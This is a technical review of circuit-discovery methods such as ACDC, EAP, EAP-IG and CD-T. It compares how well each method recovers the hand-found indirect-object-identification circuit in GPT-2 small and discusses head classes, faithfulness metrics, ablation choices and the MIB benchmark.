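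Seth and colleagues computed these scores for circuits at a sparsity setting of 0.3, which keeps 70% of the nodes in their other node-level experiments. For GPT-2 small that would be about 109 of 156 nodes, more than seven times the 15 they used to count heads. A perfect patching score is much weaker evidence for a circuit that contains most of the model than for one with 15 nodes. In a separate test of EAP-IG at the same setting, the circuit scored only 2.1 times as high as a random selection of nodes of the same size.

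The paper also gives an example of EAP-IG on the same model and task with a smaller circuit, of size 46, which scores 0.970 for patching and 0.332 for ablation. The patching score is close to the one in the table, but the ablation score is less than half as high. Other settings may also differ, since the example doesn't state its sparsity or number of prompts.

The methods that found the most reference heads didn't get the highest ablation scores. EAP-GP found ten heads and scored 0.217, while CD-T found none and scored 1.000. CD-T ranks every MLP near the top, so its circuit keeps all of them, which may explain its score. The other methods' circuits could leave out some MLPs even at 109 nodes. Setting an MLP to zero removes information that the model needs for any sentence, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name when they ablate all the MLPs after the first.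 Seth and colleagues didn't test whether the MLPs explain CD-T's score.

### Why ACDC found only two heads

Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor scores to their own protocol rather than to the search itself. Their comparison requires a fixed number of nodes, but ACDC returns however many edges survive its threshold, so they had to convert those edges into a ranking of nodes. If the surviving edges involve fewer than 15 heads, heads that ACDC rejected must fill the remaining places.

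This explanation is plausible. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with a threshold that left nine heads, all nine were in the reference circuit, and a circuit like that would leave six of the 15 places to fill. A full row from one layer is also a strange result for a search that tests edges one at a time, and looks more like the product of tied scores. But Seth and colleagues haven't tested the explanation, because they don't report a run in which ACDC keeps its own circuit size. The projection also can't fully explain the low patching score unless it discards important heads from a circuit of about 109 nodes.

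A second possible reason is that Seth and colleagues use the logit difference as their default metric. In the node test by Conmy and colleagues, ACDC's AUC on IOI is 0.10 lower with that metric than with KL divergence. The rule for deleting edges may differ too. Seth and colleagues describe ACDC as removing an edge when the task metric stays within a tolerance of the full model's value, which resembles the rule that Conmy and colleagues tried and found unstable.

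Either way, ACDC's two heads say more about one way of running it than about how well it can find the IOI circuit.

### Why CD-T has a high AUC and no overlap

CD-T had an AUC of at least about 0.9 in the test by Hsu and colleagues, but it recovered none of the 15 reference heads in the test by Seth and colleagues. The two results conflict less than they seem to.

The main difference is that MLPs and heads share the 15 places in the 2026 count. CD-T's top 15 nodes included all 12 of GPT-2 small's MLPs, which left three places for heads. Even if all three had been reference heads, the recall would have been 0.20, lower than IBCircuit's. Three heads picked at random would miss all 15 reference heads 72% of the time. The count therefore gives almost no information about how CD-T ranks the other 141 heads, while the AUC from Hsu and colleagues depends on the order of all 144 and ignores the MLPs.

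Three wrong heads at the top of a ranking would also lower the AUC only slightly. If the next 26 heads were exactly the reference circuit, only 3 × 26 = 78 of the 3,068 pairs would be in the wrong order, and the AUC would be 0.975. The same ranking could therefore produce both results.

However, the two versions of CD-T seem to disagree about which heads come first. The eight heads that Hsu and colleagues name from the first round of their search are all in the reference circuit and include the three name movers. If CircuitKIT's version had scored the same heads highest, its three places would probably have included at least one name mover.

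The shorter reference list could account for some of this. The three heads that CD-T selected might be among the 11 on the list of 26 but not on the list of 15. Those 11 include the two negative name movers, both of which Hsu and colleagues found in their first round. Scoring the three heads against the full list would settle the question, but Seth and colleagues report only the comparison with 15.

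The implementations also differ in what they count as relevant. Hsu and colleagues subtract each head's average output on ABC prompts, so anything IOI and ABC prompts share, such as sentence grammar, counts as irrelevant. Seth and colleagues classify CD-T as a method that needs only clean prompts. Without the ABC averages, it's hard to see how their version could separate information about the repeated name from information the model needs for any sentence, and failing to separate them would favour the MLPs. The search may also differ, since Hsu and colleagues work backwards in rounds, whereas Seth and colleagues describe a method that attributes the prediction directly to each component. The approximations Seth and colleagues document concern rotary position embeddings and gated MLPs, and GPT-2 has neither.

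The single seed is the least likely explanation. A different sample of prompts could change which three heads make the list, but it probably wouldn't push all 12 MLPs out of the top 15. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three samples of prompts for this task, and the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.80, so two circuits of 109 nodes would share about 97. They don't report this overlap for CD-T.

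Seth and colleagues instead conclude from CD-T's scores that it found a circuit that reproduces the behaviour with components other than the known heads. Their measurements don't support this, because the patching and ablation scores belong to the larger circuit. If that circuit has 109 nodes, 12 of them MLPs, the other 97 are heads. A random choice of 97 heads would include about 17 of the 26 reference heads, so the circuit that scored 1.000 on ablation may well contain most of them.

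Of these explanations, only competition from MLPs has direct support, because Seth and colleagues counted the MLPs in CD-T's top 15. They didn't test the effect of the key, the implementation or the seed. Running CircuitKIT's version of CD-T on the 144 heads alone and scoring it against all 26 would show how much of the gap the MLPs explain, but neither group reports that experiment.

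## Which head classes each method finds and misses

An AUC or a count of heads doesn't show whether a method misses heads at random or misses a whole class, such as the negative name movers. No paper compares all six methods by class. The evidence for ACDC comes mainly from two circuits that Conmy and colleagues describe, for EAP from a plot of edge scores, and for CD-T from a class-by-class discussion of the hand-found circuit.

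### The nine heads ACDC keeps at a high threshold

With τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned a circuit of nine heads, all of them among the 26 in the reference circuit. Nine heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would all be in the reference circuit about once in 18 million draws, so chance can't explain the result. But ACDC missed the other 17 reference heads, and Conmy and colleagues don't explain why they chose this threshold.

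It is less clear which nine heads these are. Conmy and colleagues show them in a diagram but don't list them in the text, and their appendix gives two conflicting descriptions. In the first, the circuit includes previous token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers. In the second, which is about ACDC's limitations, the circuit has no previous token heads or negative name movers.

The three classes in the first description have 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 members, so a nine-head circuit drawn only from them would have to contain every one. If the second description is right, S-inhibition heads and name movers can account for at most seven of the nine heads, and at least two must be duplicate token, induction or backup heads.

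The second description fits the mechanism better. Wang and colleagues report that the S-inhibition heads read a signal at the second "John" that only duplicate token and induction heads write, so a circuit with neither class would lack this step. Yet Conmy and colleagues report that their nine heads are sufficient for the task and form three layers of composition, which could be an induction head feeding an S-inhibition head, which in turn feeds a name mover. "Previous token heads" in the first description may therefore be a slip, although this is only an inference. Under either description, the circuit could contain S-inhibition heads and name movers.

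### Why ACDC misses the negative name movers

A threshold about 14 times lower, 0.00398, gave a circuit of 443 edges. It included previous token heads, both negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10), and many heads outside the reference circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues call these outside heads extraneous but don't test whether they affect the task, so some could be heads that the hand analysis overlooked. The two runs also used different graphs, so the threshold may not be the only reason their circuits differ.

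When ACDC used the logit difference, it didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold. ACDC deletes an edge if removing it lowers the logit difference by less than the threshold. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 2.2, and one head adds 0.5 to it while another subtracts 0.5. Removing the first head lowers the logit difference to 1.7, so ACDC keeps that head if the threshold is below 0.5. Removing the second, a negative name mover, raises it to 2.7, so ACDC deletes that head's edges at any positive threshold.

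| | Remove the head that adds 0.5 | Remove the head that subtracts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Logit difference | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Fall in the logit difference | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rise in KL divergence | 0.013 | 0.010 |

When ACDC uses the logit difference, it deletes an edge if removing it lowers the logit difference by less than τ. A threshold of 0.3 keeps the first head. Removing the second head raises the logit difference, so ACDC deletes that head at any positive threshold. With KL divergence, removing either head increases the divergence because it moves the circuit's output away from the model's. In this example, a threshold of 0.00398 would keep both heads, and 0.0575 would delete both.

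KL divergence therefore lets ACDC find negative heads, but only if their effect exceeds the threshold. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues recovered them only at very small thresholds, which also kept many other heads in the circuit. They leave finding negative heads at higher thresholds to future work.

The two-sided rule for the logit difference would also keep negative heads, but it did worse on IOI than the one-sided rule, so a criterion that can keep these heads doesn't guarantee a better circuit.

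Conmy and colleagues report that subnetwork probing also tends to miss the negative name movers, but they don't give a breakdown by class. The method's penalty on circuit size could have the same effect as a high threshold. At λ = 10, switching off a component can reduce the penalty by 0.064. Removing the second head in the table raises the KL divergence by only 0.010, so training would tend to switch it off. The penalty for keeping a component falls below 0.010 only when λ is less than about 1.6.

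Measuring effects by probability difference can also make negative heads look less important than they are. In the example, removing either the helpful head or the harmful head changes the logit difference by 0.5, but removing the helpful head lowers the probability difference between "Mary" and "John" by 0.11, while removing the harmful head raises it by only 0.07. Hanna and colleagues avoid the probability difference on tasks with a single correct answer, partly because earlier work found that it can hide components with a negative effect.

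### EAP's scores by head class

Syed and colleagues grouped EAP's scores on IOI by the class of the head where each edge starts. A score is the estimated change in the logit difference when the edge is patched:

- Name mover edges have mostly negative scores, because patching them removes information that the model needs to choose "Mary".
- Negative name mover edges have mostly positive scores, because patching them raises the logit difference.
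- Edges from the previous token, duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads have scores centred on zero.

The first two results match the functions that Wang and colleagues attributed to these heads. Despite the third result, the other four classes may still be important, because a group's scores can centre on zero when large positive and negative scores cancel out, as well as when each score is small.

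Both are plausible here. A name mover writes directly to the output, so a single edge can carry most of its effect. Previous token head 2.2 affects the output only through later heads. In the reference key, it has eight edges to the four induction heads, one to each head's key input and one to each head's value input. If its total effect were −0.4 and split evenly among these edges, each would score −0.05. This is smaller in magnitude than the 0.077 cut-off that Syed and colleagues used to draw their IOI circuit, so all eight edges would be dropped.

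The S-inhibition heads could produce scores of both signs because they send their signal to the queries of both the name movers and the negative name movers. Patching one of these edges into a name mover should lower the logit difference, while patching one into a negative name mover should raise it, because that head would then attend less to "Mary" and suppress it less.

#### Why absolute values keep the negative heads

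EAP ranks edges by absolute score, so negative heads can stay in its circuits. The table ranks four made-up edges, first by how much removing each edge lowers the logit difference, and then by the absolute value of that change.

| Edge | Score | Rank by loss when removed | Rank by absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover → output | −0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| S-inhibition head → name mover | −0.10 | 2 | 3 |
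| Unrelated head → output | 0.01 | 3 | 4 |
| Negative name mover → output | 0.40 | 4 | 2 |

A two-edge circuit includes the negative name mover only under the second ranking. The first ranking places it below an edge that has nothing to do with the task. In GPT-2 small, that ranking would put it at the bottom of more than 32,000 edges, so even a very large circuit would leave it out.

Hanna and colleagues use absolute scores in EAP-IG for the same reason. They point out that choosing edges by their signed scores would give a circuit that does better on the task but leaves out components that matter because they make the model worse at it. They want circuits to be complete as well as faithful, meaning that no important component is missing. They couldn't show that their own circuits are complete, because testing this takes a lot of computation and it is unclear which ablations to use.

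#### Which heads EAP and EAP-IG find

The best evidence on whole heads comes from the 2026 comparison by Seth and colleagues. The top 15 nodes of EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP were concentrated in the middle and late layers, on the name movers and S-inhibition heads. These two classes have seven members, but EAP and EAP-IG each found nine reference heads and EAP-GP found ten. EAP and EAP-IG must therefore each have found at least two heads from other classes, and EAP-GP at least three, but Seth and colleagues don't list them in the text.

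A head class whose edge scores centre on zero shouldn't count as missed, because a head needs only a few strong edges to stand out. EAP ranked S-inhibition heads among its top nodes, even though the scores for edges from that class centre on zero in the plot by Syed and colleagues. The ranking and the plot come from different papers, which used different prompts and scored different units, so they don't directly contradict each other.

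The comparison's answer key of 15 heads probably leaves out the negative name movers, in which case the comparison can't show whether EAP finds them. Their large scores in the 2023 edge plot suggest that EAP does.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with the hand-found IOI circuit, using each method's top 1 to 200 edges and leaving out the MLPs. The two methods had similar precision and recall on edges. EAP-IG did better on heads at first, but slightly worse once recall was high. They don't break the results down by class, so we can't tell which heads EAP-IG was slow to find.

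Hanna and colleagues describe an EAP circuit that contains at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit. If those nodes are the 26 heads, the EAP circuit includes at least 24 of them, and therefore at least six of the eight backup name movers. They don't give the EAP circuit's size, so EAP may have to include many heads from outside the hand-found circuit to recover that many backup heads.

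### What CD-T finds, class by class

Hsu and colleagues attribute CD-T's high AUC to the fact that it can find negative and supporting heads, including the backup name movers, which they say other algorithms struggle to find. In the first round of the search on IOI, CD-T found all three name movers, both negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) and three of the eight backup name movers (10.2, 10.6 and 10.10).

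After this first round, they stopped following their automatic search exactly. They used the analysis by Wang and colleagues to choose which heads to target and which token positions to examine, and reported the heads with high relevance:

| Target | Position searched | Reference heads found | Differences from the reference circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | the final "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | 8.6 isn't listed, and some other heads also look relevant |
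| S-inhibition heads | the second "John" | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 3.0 | 5.10 appears, but 6.9 doesn't |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | 3.0 | 3.0 mostly drowns out the other duplicate token heads |
| Induction heads | the token after the first "John" | 4.11, with 2.2 close behind | Other heads also look relevant |

Together with the first round, this gives 17 of the 26 reference heads if 2.2 counts. The missing nine are heads 8.6 and 6.9, duplicate token heads 0.1 and 0.10, and five backup name movers. The agreement is good, but it overstates what the automatic search would find on a new task, where a researcher wouldn't know which positions to look at. The AUC is based on the automatic search and isn't broken down by class.

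The evidence for the claim about other algorithms is weaker. Hsu and colleagues don't report how many negative or backup heads EAP and ACDC found in their test. The claim fits ACDC's trouble with the negative name movers, but it fits EAP less well, because EAP gives the edges from those heads large scores and selects edges by absolute score. Finding three of the eight backup heads is also a modest result.

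#### Whether the unsigned score explains the negative heads

Hsu and colleagues credit CD-T's success with negative heads to its relevance ratio, which has no sign. Their pseudocode uses this ratio in every round, which would explain why the first round found 10.7 and 11.10. However, the first round targets the model's output, and for that case they recommend the task metric, here the logit difference, which has a sign. With that metric, a negative name mover would get a negative score and rank near the bottom unless the search also took absolute values.

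The same pseudocode prunes any head whose removal improves the circuit's performance. If performance means the logit difference, removing the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, should usually improve it, so pruning would delete these heads after the search had found them. In the main text, Hsu and colleagues instead describe removing the heads with the smallest impact, and they sometimes skip pruning. Whether the final circuit contains the negative name movers therefore depends on which version a researcher runs.

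### Why backup name movers are hard to find

The backup name movers matter mainly when the name movers are removed, but most of the methods measure components while the name movers are still working. A made-up model with two heads shows the effect. Head N is a name mover, and head B is a backup in a later layer. On the IOI prompt, N adds 3 to the logit difference, and B adds 3 minus whatever it receives from N. The corrupted prompt has no correct name, so both heads add 0.

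| What is patched | N adds | B adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Head B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Head N | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the edge N → output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the edge N → B | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Removing either head costs nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Someone who patched one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. The six methods use different measurements, and they fail in different ways:

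- Subnetwork probing needs only one of the two heads to reproduce the output, so it saves on the penalty by switching the other off. Nothing in the loss favours N over B, and it could keep the backup and drop the name mover.
- ACDC keeps N and loses B. Patching N's edge to the output costs 3, because B still receives N's clean output and stays quiet. Patching B's edge to the output costs nothing, so ACDC deletes it. The order of these two tests makes no difference.
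- Head importance scores both heads zero. Raising N's output by 1 raises the logit difference by 1 directly, but lowers it by 1 through B, so the gradient is zero. B's output is 0 on both prompts, so its score is zero whatever the gradient.
- EAP scores N → output at −3, N → B at 3 and B → output at 0. Its top two edges lead into B but not out of it. B therefore counts as found if one edge is enough, but not if the circuit must connect each head to the output.

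Whether EAP-IG and CD-T would find B depends on how B computes its output, which the example doesn't specify. EAP-IG finds a backup head only if the name movers fail on the blended prompts while the backup can still identify the right name. CD-T analyses the intact run, so it can find only what a backup head already contributes there.

An OR gate is a different kind of redundancy because both of its inputs are active all the time. In the OR gate that Conmy and colleagues built, ACDC and subnetwork probing each kept one head, while head importance, which is gradient-based, found neither. When both heads output 1, the gate's ReLU receives −1, where its slope is zero, so a small change in either head doesn't change the output. Conmy and colleagues note that gradient-based scoring of edges is no better at finding OR gates.

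Two of the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, 9.0 and 9.7, can't respond to the loss of a name mover, because they run in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0. Apart from rescaling at the end of the model, they write the same thing whether or not the name movers work. The other six are in layers 10 and 11, where they can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9. CD-T's first round found three of these six in the intact model, which suggests that they aren't completely inactive there.

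To find the whole class, a search would have to remove the name movers and then score the remaining heads again, as Wang and colleagues did by hand. None of the six methods does this.

### Results by class and method

In the table below, "found" means a paper reports at least one head from the class. ACDC's results use KL divergence unless the table gives another metric. The EAP column combines edge scores from 2023 with results for whole heads from 2024 and 2026. The CD-T column includes the rounds that followed the hand analysis.

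| Class (number of heads) | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance | EAP | EAP-IG | CD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token (2) | Found at τ = 0.00398; descriptions conflict at 0.0575 | Not reported | Not reported | Edge scores centred on zero | Not reported | 4.11 found, 2.2 close behind |
| Duplicate token (3) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Edge scores centred on zero | Not reported | 3.0 found, the others mostly drowned out |
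| Induction (4) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Edge scores centred on zero | Not reported | 5.5, 5.8 and 5.9 found, 6.9 missed |
| S-inhibition (4) | Found at τ = 0.0575 | Not reported | Not reported | Found, though edge scores centre on zero | Found | 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 found, 8.6 not listed |
| Name mover (3) | Found at τ = 0.0575 | Not reported | Not reported | Found; edge scores mostly negative | Found | All three found |
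| Negative name mover (2) | Both found at τ = 0.00398; never with the logit difference | Tends to miss them | Not reported | Edge scores mostly positive | Not reported | Both found |
| Backup name mover (8) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Probably at least six, in a circuit of unstated size | Not reported | 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10 found |

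## Whether circuits with the right heads reproduce the behaviour

The results so far measure how closely a method's circuit matches the 26 heads, but not whether that circuit, running on its own, still completes the sentence with "Mary". A faithfulness test measures this directly, and a circuit can fail it even when it contains almost all the right heads. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues found an EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the reference nodes but recovered none of the model's behaviour.

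### Normalised faithfulness

To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues run GPT-2 small on the clean prompt and patch every edge outside the circuit with its value on the corrupted prompt. They rescale the resulting logit difference so that the full model scores 1 and a circuit with no edges scores 0. Seth and colleagues later used the same formula for their patching score.

On IOI, the full model's logit difference averages 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. The corrupted average is close to zero because the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, so little in the prompt favours "Mary" over "John". A circuit with a logit difference of 2.29 therefore scores (2.29 − 0.03)/(3.80 − 0.03) = 0.60.

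Scores can also fall outside 0 to 1. A logit difference of 4.56 gives 1.20, which means the circuit favours "Mary" by a larger margin than the model does. A circuit without the negative name movers could easily score above 1. A score of 1.20 is as far from the model's behaviour as 0.80.

### Circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching

Hanna and colleagues generated 1,000 IOI sentences and scored every edge with EAP, EAP-IG and real activation patching, which patches one edge at a time. EAP approximates the values that activation patching gives, so the activation patching circuits indicate how well EAP would do if its estimates were exact. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges from each ranking, working backwards from the output, and removed any node left without an incoming or outgoing edge. They aimed for a circuit with 1–2% of the model's edges, or roughly 325 to 650, that recovered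 at least 85% of the model's performance.

With the logit difference as the metric, the activation patching circuits soon pass a faithfulness of 0.8. The EAP and EAP-IG circuits level off at 0.6, which corresponds to a logit difference of about 2.3. Integrated gradients made circuits more faithful on four of the other five tasks, but on IOI the EAP-IG circuits remained less faithful than the activation patching circuits.

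Activation patching no longer leads when it uses KL divergence. KL divergence helped ACDC match the reference edges on the ROC tests, so the best metric for matching the hand-found circuit need not be the best for finding a faithful one. The faithfulness test uses the logit difference, which gives that metric an advantage.

Larger circuits aren't always more faithful. EAP's faithfulness curve on IOI has a spike, which EAP-IG reproduces when it uses only two steps. A researcher who tested a single circuit size could happen to choose the one at the spike and report a result that the method doesn't reach at neighbouring sizes.

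### How a circuit with the right heads can score zero

The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the reference nodes had a faithfulness of 0% on IOI, so its logit difference was about 0.03, about the same as the whole model's on the corrupted prompt. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than scored 51%. The 0% is hard to reconcile with EAP's plateau at 0.6, so the circuit is probably smaller than those on the plateau. Hanna and colleagues may also have built it by taking the top-scoring edges without the backwards search, as they did in their other overlap tests.

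A circuit with the right heads can fail to reproduce the behaviour because a single edge is missing. In a made-up model, the token embeddings feed the first MLP, the MLP feeds head A, A feeds head B, and B feeds the output. The logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A circuit that lacks only the edge from the embeddings to the MLP has all three nodes and three of the four edges. But its MLP receives the corrupted prompt's embeddings, so A and B pass on corrupted information and the logit difference is 0.

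In this example, Hanna and colleagues' pruning would delete the MLP because it has no incoming edge, and would then delete A and B. In GPT-2 small, however, the first MLP has 13 possible incoming edges, one from the embeddings and one from each head in layer 0. If a circuit keeps one weak edge from a layer-0 head to this MLP, it also keeps the MLP, even though nearly all of the MLP's input is corrupted.

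Hanna and colleagues think this edge probably explains EAP's failure on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuit of about 250 edges overlapped more with the activation patching circuit than EAP-IG's did but was much less faithful. They don't identify the cause on IOI, but it could plausibly be the same edge, since Wang and colleagues found that the first MLP is the only one whose removal alone seriously harms performance. Hanna and colleagues leave MLPs out when they compare circuits with the reference, so an EAP circuit could lack every MLP edge and still contain all the reference nodes.

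A circuit with the right heads could also fail to reproduce the behaviour if it lacks edges between them. If a circuit contained the name movers and the S-inhibition heads but not the 12 edges that carry the S-inhibition signal to the name movers' queries, the name movers would have no information about which name is repeated. They would probably give "Mary" and "John" similar attention, and the logit difference would be near zero.

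### How well the 26 heads reproduce the behaviour

Wang and colleagues tested the hand-found circuit by setting every other head to its average on ABC prompts. The logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives their 87% figure. They considered this test insufficient because a model could contain two identical mechanisms that can each do the task alone. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful but leave out half of what the model uses.

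They therefore added a test of completeness. If C is the circuit, M is the model and F is the average logit difference, the incompleteness score for a set of heads K is

$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

To measure incompleteness, the researcher removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compares their logit differences. This can reveal missing backup heads. Removing the three name movers lowers the full model's logit difference by only 5%, to about 3.4, because the backup name movers take over. A circuit without the backup heads would have nothing left to copy "Mary", so its logit difference would fall to around zero and the incompleteness score would be about 3.4.

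A complete circuit should score low for every subset K of its heads, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that a greedy search built one head at a time to maximise the score. The random subsets and the classes all scored low. The greedy search found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. The greedy subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret most of them. The circuit therefore responds very differently from the model when some subsets of heads are removed.

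Their third test, minimality, checks for unnecessary heads. A head passes if, for some set K of other heads in the circuit, removing it along with K gives a noticeably different logit difference from removing K alone. All 26 heads passed, but the smallest effects were about 1% of the model's logit difference. An effect that small shows that a head does something, but it is a weak reason to require other methods to find that head.

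Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit with only 13 heads, made up of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. They give its faithfulness score as 0.1 and call it comparable to the full circuit's. If 0.1 is a gap on the same scale as the full circuit's 0.46, the simpler circuit is closer to the model, at about 97% faithfulness. This would make sense, because it has no negative name movers to lower the logit difference. A method could miss half of the reference heads and still find a highly faithful circuit. Removing whole classes of heads shows that the simpler circuit is incomplete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

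Conmy and colleagues tested the 1,041-edge version of the hand-found reference circuit by patching all other edges with corrupted values. Its logit difference was 3.24, 79% of the full model's 4.11. The KL divergence was 0.44, which means roughly that the circuit gives the words the model expects about 64% of the probability the model gives them (a geometric average, e^−0.44). Hanna and colleagues set a standard of 85% for automatically found circuits, which the hand-found circuit meets in Wang and colleagues' test but not in this one.

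### The same circuit under different ablations

The gap between 87% and 79% may have little to do with the circuit, because the two groups used different prompts, ablation values, and units. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed one part of the test at a time.

| What they changed | Effect on the circuit's score |
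|---|---|
| Ablating edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Using values from individual ABC prompts instead of an average | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablating at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Averaging over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Testing only prompts that name the subject first ("John and Mary") | Higher than with "Mary and John" |
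| Averaging each prompt's percentage instead of taking the percentage of the averages | Much higher |

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues specify their circuit by its edges and token positions, so the test that best matches their claim ablates edges and distinguishes token positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

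Two prompts are enough to show the arithmetic behind the last row of the table. If the model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the circuit's average is 2 and the model's is 2.25, which gives 89%, but the percentages for each prompt are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The percentage can be enormous for a prompt on which the model is nearly undecided, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands. They also found a wide spread among ordinary prompts. The 87% is therefore an average over many prompts on which the circuit does much better or much worse than the model, and Wang and colleagues' explanation of the mechanism doesn't account for that variation.

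Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, a faithful circuit must include the parts that determine that the next word is a name, while under mean ablation over ABC prompts it only needs to choose between names. Both circuits are valid, though they will have different heads and edges.

Miller and colleagues re-examined the two small compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues had used. Conmy and colleagues' answer key contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring searched with corrupted activations. In one model, an edge in the key carries only token positions, which are the same in the original and corrupted prompts, so patching it changes nothing. When Miller and colleagues replaced the key with the edges needed under corrupted activations and scored all three methods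 at the edge level, each method recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC's low AUCs on these models with corrupted activations therefore came from a mismatch between the search and the answer key.

### A benchmark without the 26 heads

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores methods on IOI in GPT-2 small without using the hand-found circuit. It has 40,000 IOI prompts, and its private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Each method produces circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness f of each one. Two scores summarise the resulting curve, where k is the share of edges in the circuit:

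$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 \big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit departs from the model in either direction, so 0 is best. If a circuit drops the negative name movers and reaches a faithfulness of 1.2, its CPR goes up, but the 0.2 above the full model's faithfulness of 1 also adds to its CMD. CMD is therefore the better measure of whether a circuit behaves like GPT-2 small.

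The table gives the CMD scores for IOI in GPT-2 small. "Counterfactual" means that the method replaced activations with values from a matched prompt, as the benchmark's own test does.

| Method | Ablation during the search | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching of every edge | Counterfactual | 0.02 |
| EAP | Counterfactual | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending the embeddings | Counterfactual | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending internal activations | Counterfactual | 0.03 |
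| UGS, which trains masks on edges | Counterfactual | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of nodes, with integrated gradients | Counterfactual | 0.27 |
| EAP | Average values | 0.29 |
| EAP | Values trained to do the least harm | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | Counterfactual | 0.38 |
| Information flow routes, which compares the vectors nodes write and read | None | 0.42 |
| Random scores | None | 0.75 |

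The comparison includes only two of the six methods under their own names, EAP and EAP-IG. It also includes UGS, which is closely related to the edge version of subnetwork probing, and attribution patching of nodes, which is nearly the same as head importance scoring. It omits ACDC and CD-T.

EAP scores about ten times worse when it ablates with average values instead of counterfactual ones. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual searches to do better because they match the test conditions. The result also agrees with Miller and colleagues' argument that the ablation method partly defines the circuit.

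The top five methods are too close to rank. Their scores differ by 0.01, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for activation patching because it runs so slowly. CMD is also insensitive to the small circuits that researchers want to study, because circuits with more than half of the model's edges account for half of the integral, while those with less than 2% account for only 2% of it. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.6 at every size up to 5% of the edges and of 1 from 10% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03, the same as EAP's. The benchmark is therefore compatible with the plateau Hanna and colleagues found, since their largest circuits, with 1,000 edges, contain only 3% of the graph.

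A method would get the random score of 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing until they included every edge, with 0.5 coming from the first half of the range and 0.25 from the second. Among the methods that search with counterfactual values, those that score nodes get 0.27 and 0.38, much closer to complete failure than those that score edges, which get 0.02 or 0.03.

Researchers have since competed on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective entries in the circuit track included those that combined several methods and those that filtered out components that contributed unstably to the behaviour. These results replace the baselines as a guide to the best methods across the benchmark's tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, however, the baselines were already within 0.03 of a perfect CMD, so better methods have little room to improve.

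### CD-T and circuits made of whole heads

Hsu and colleagues claim that on all their tasks, including IOI, CD-T's circuits perfectly match the model's performance (a faithfulness of 1) with fewer nodes than the circuits of competing methods. But CD-T stops searching when the circuit performs almost as well as the full model, so a high score is partly a result of the stopping rule. A high score doesn't show that the circuit contains every head the model uses.

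A circuit with few nodes can still have many edges. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges, because every later component receives its clean output. An early head has hundreds of these edges, while a head in the last layer has two. By this count, the 26 reference heads have 3,641 edges without the MLPs, or 11% of the graph. The edge version of the same circuit has 1,041 edges, including those of the MLPs. A circuit of whole heads therefore lets through far more information than an edge circuit with the same heads, even when both score perfectly.

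Seth and colleagues reported a perfect ablation score for CD-T in 2026, but that score can't confirm Hsu and colleagues' claim because the two implementations may differ.

### Overlap with the reference circuit as a test

Overlap with the 26 heads is still useful because a faithful circuit can produce the right answer in a different way from the model. Suppose that some heads add 5.8 to a model's logit difference and others subtract 2.0, for a total of 3.8. A circuit that omits every negative head and about a third of the positive contribution would also total 3.8. Its faithfulness would be 1, but a researcher studying only that circuit would not learn that the negative heads exist. Comparing it with the 26 heads would show that they are missing.

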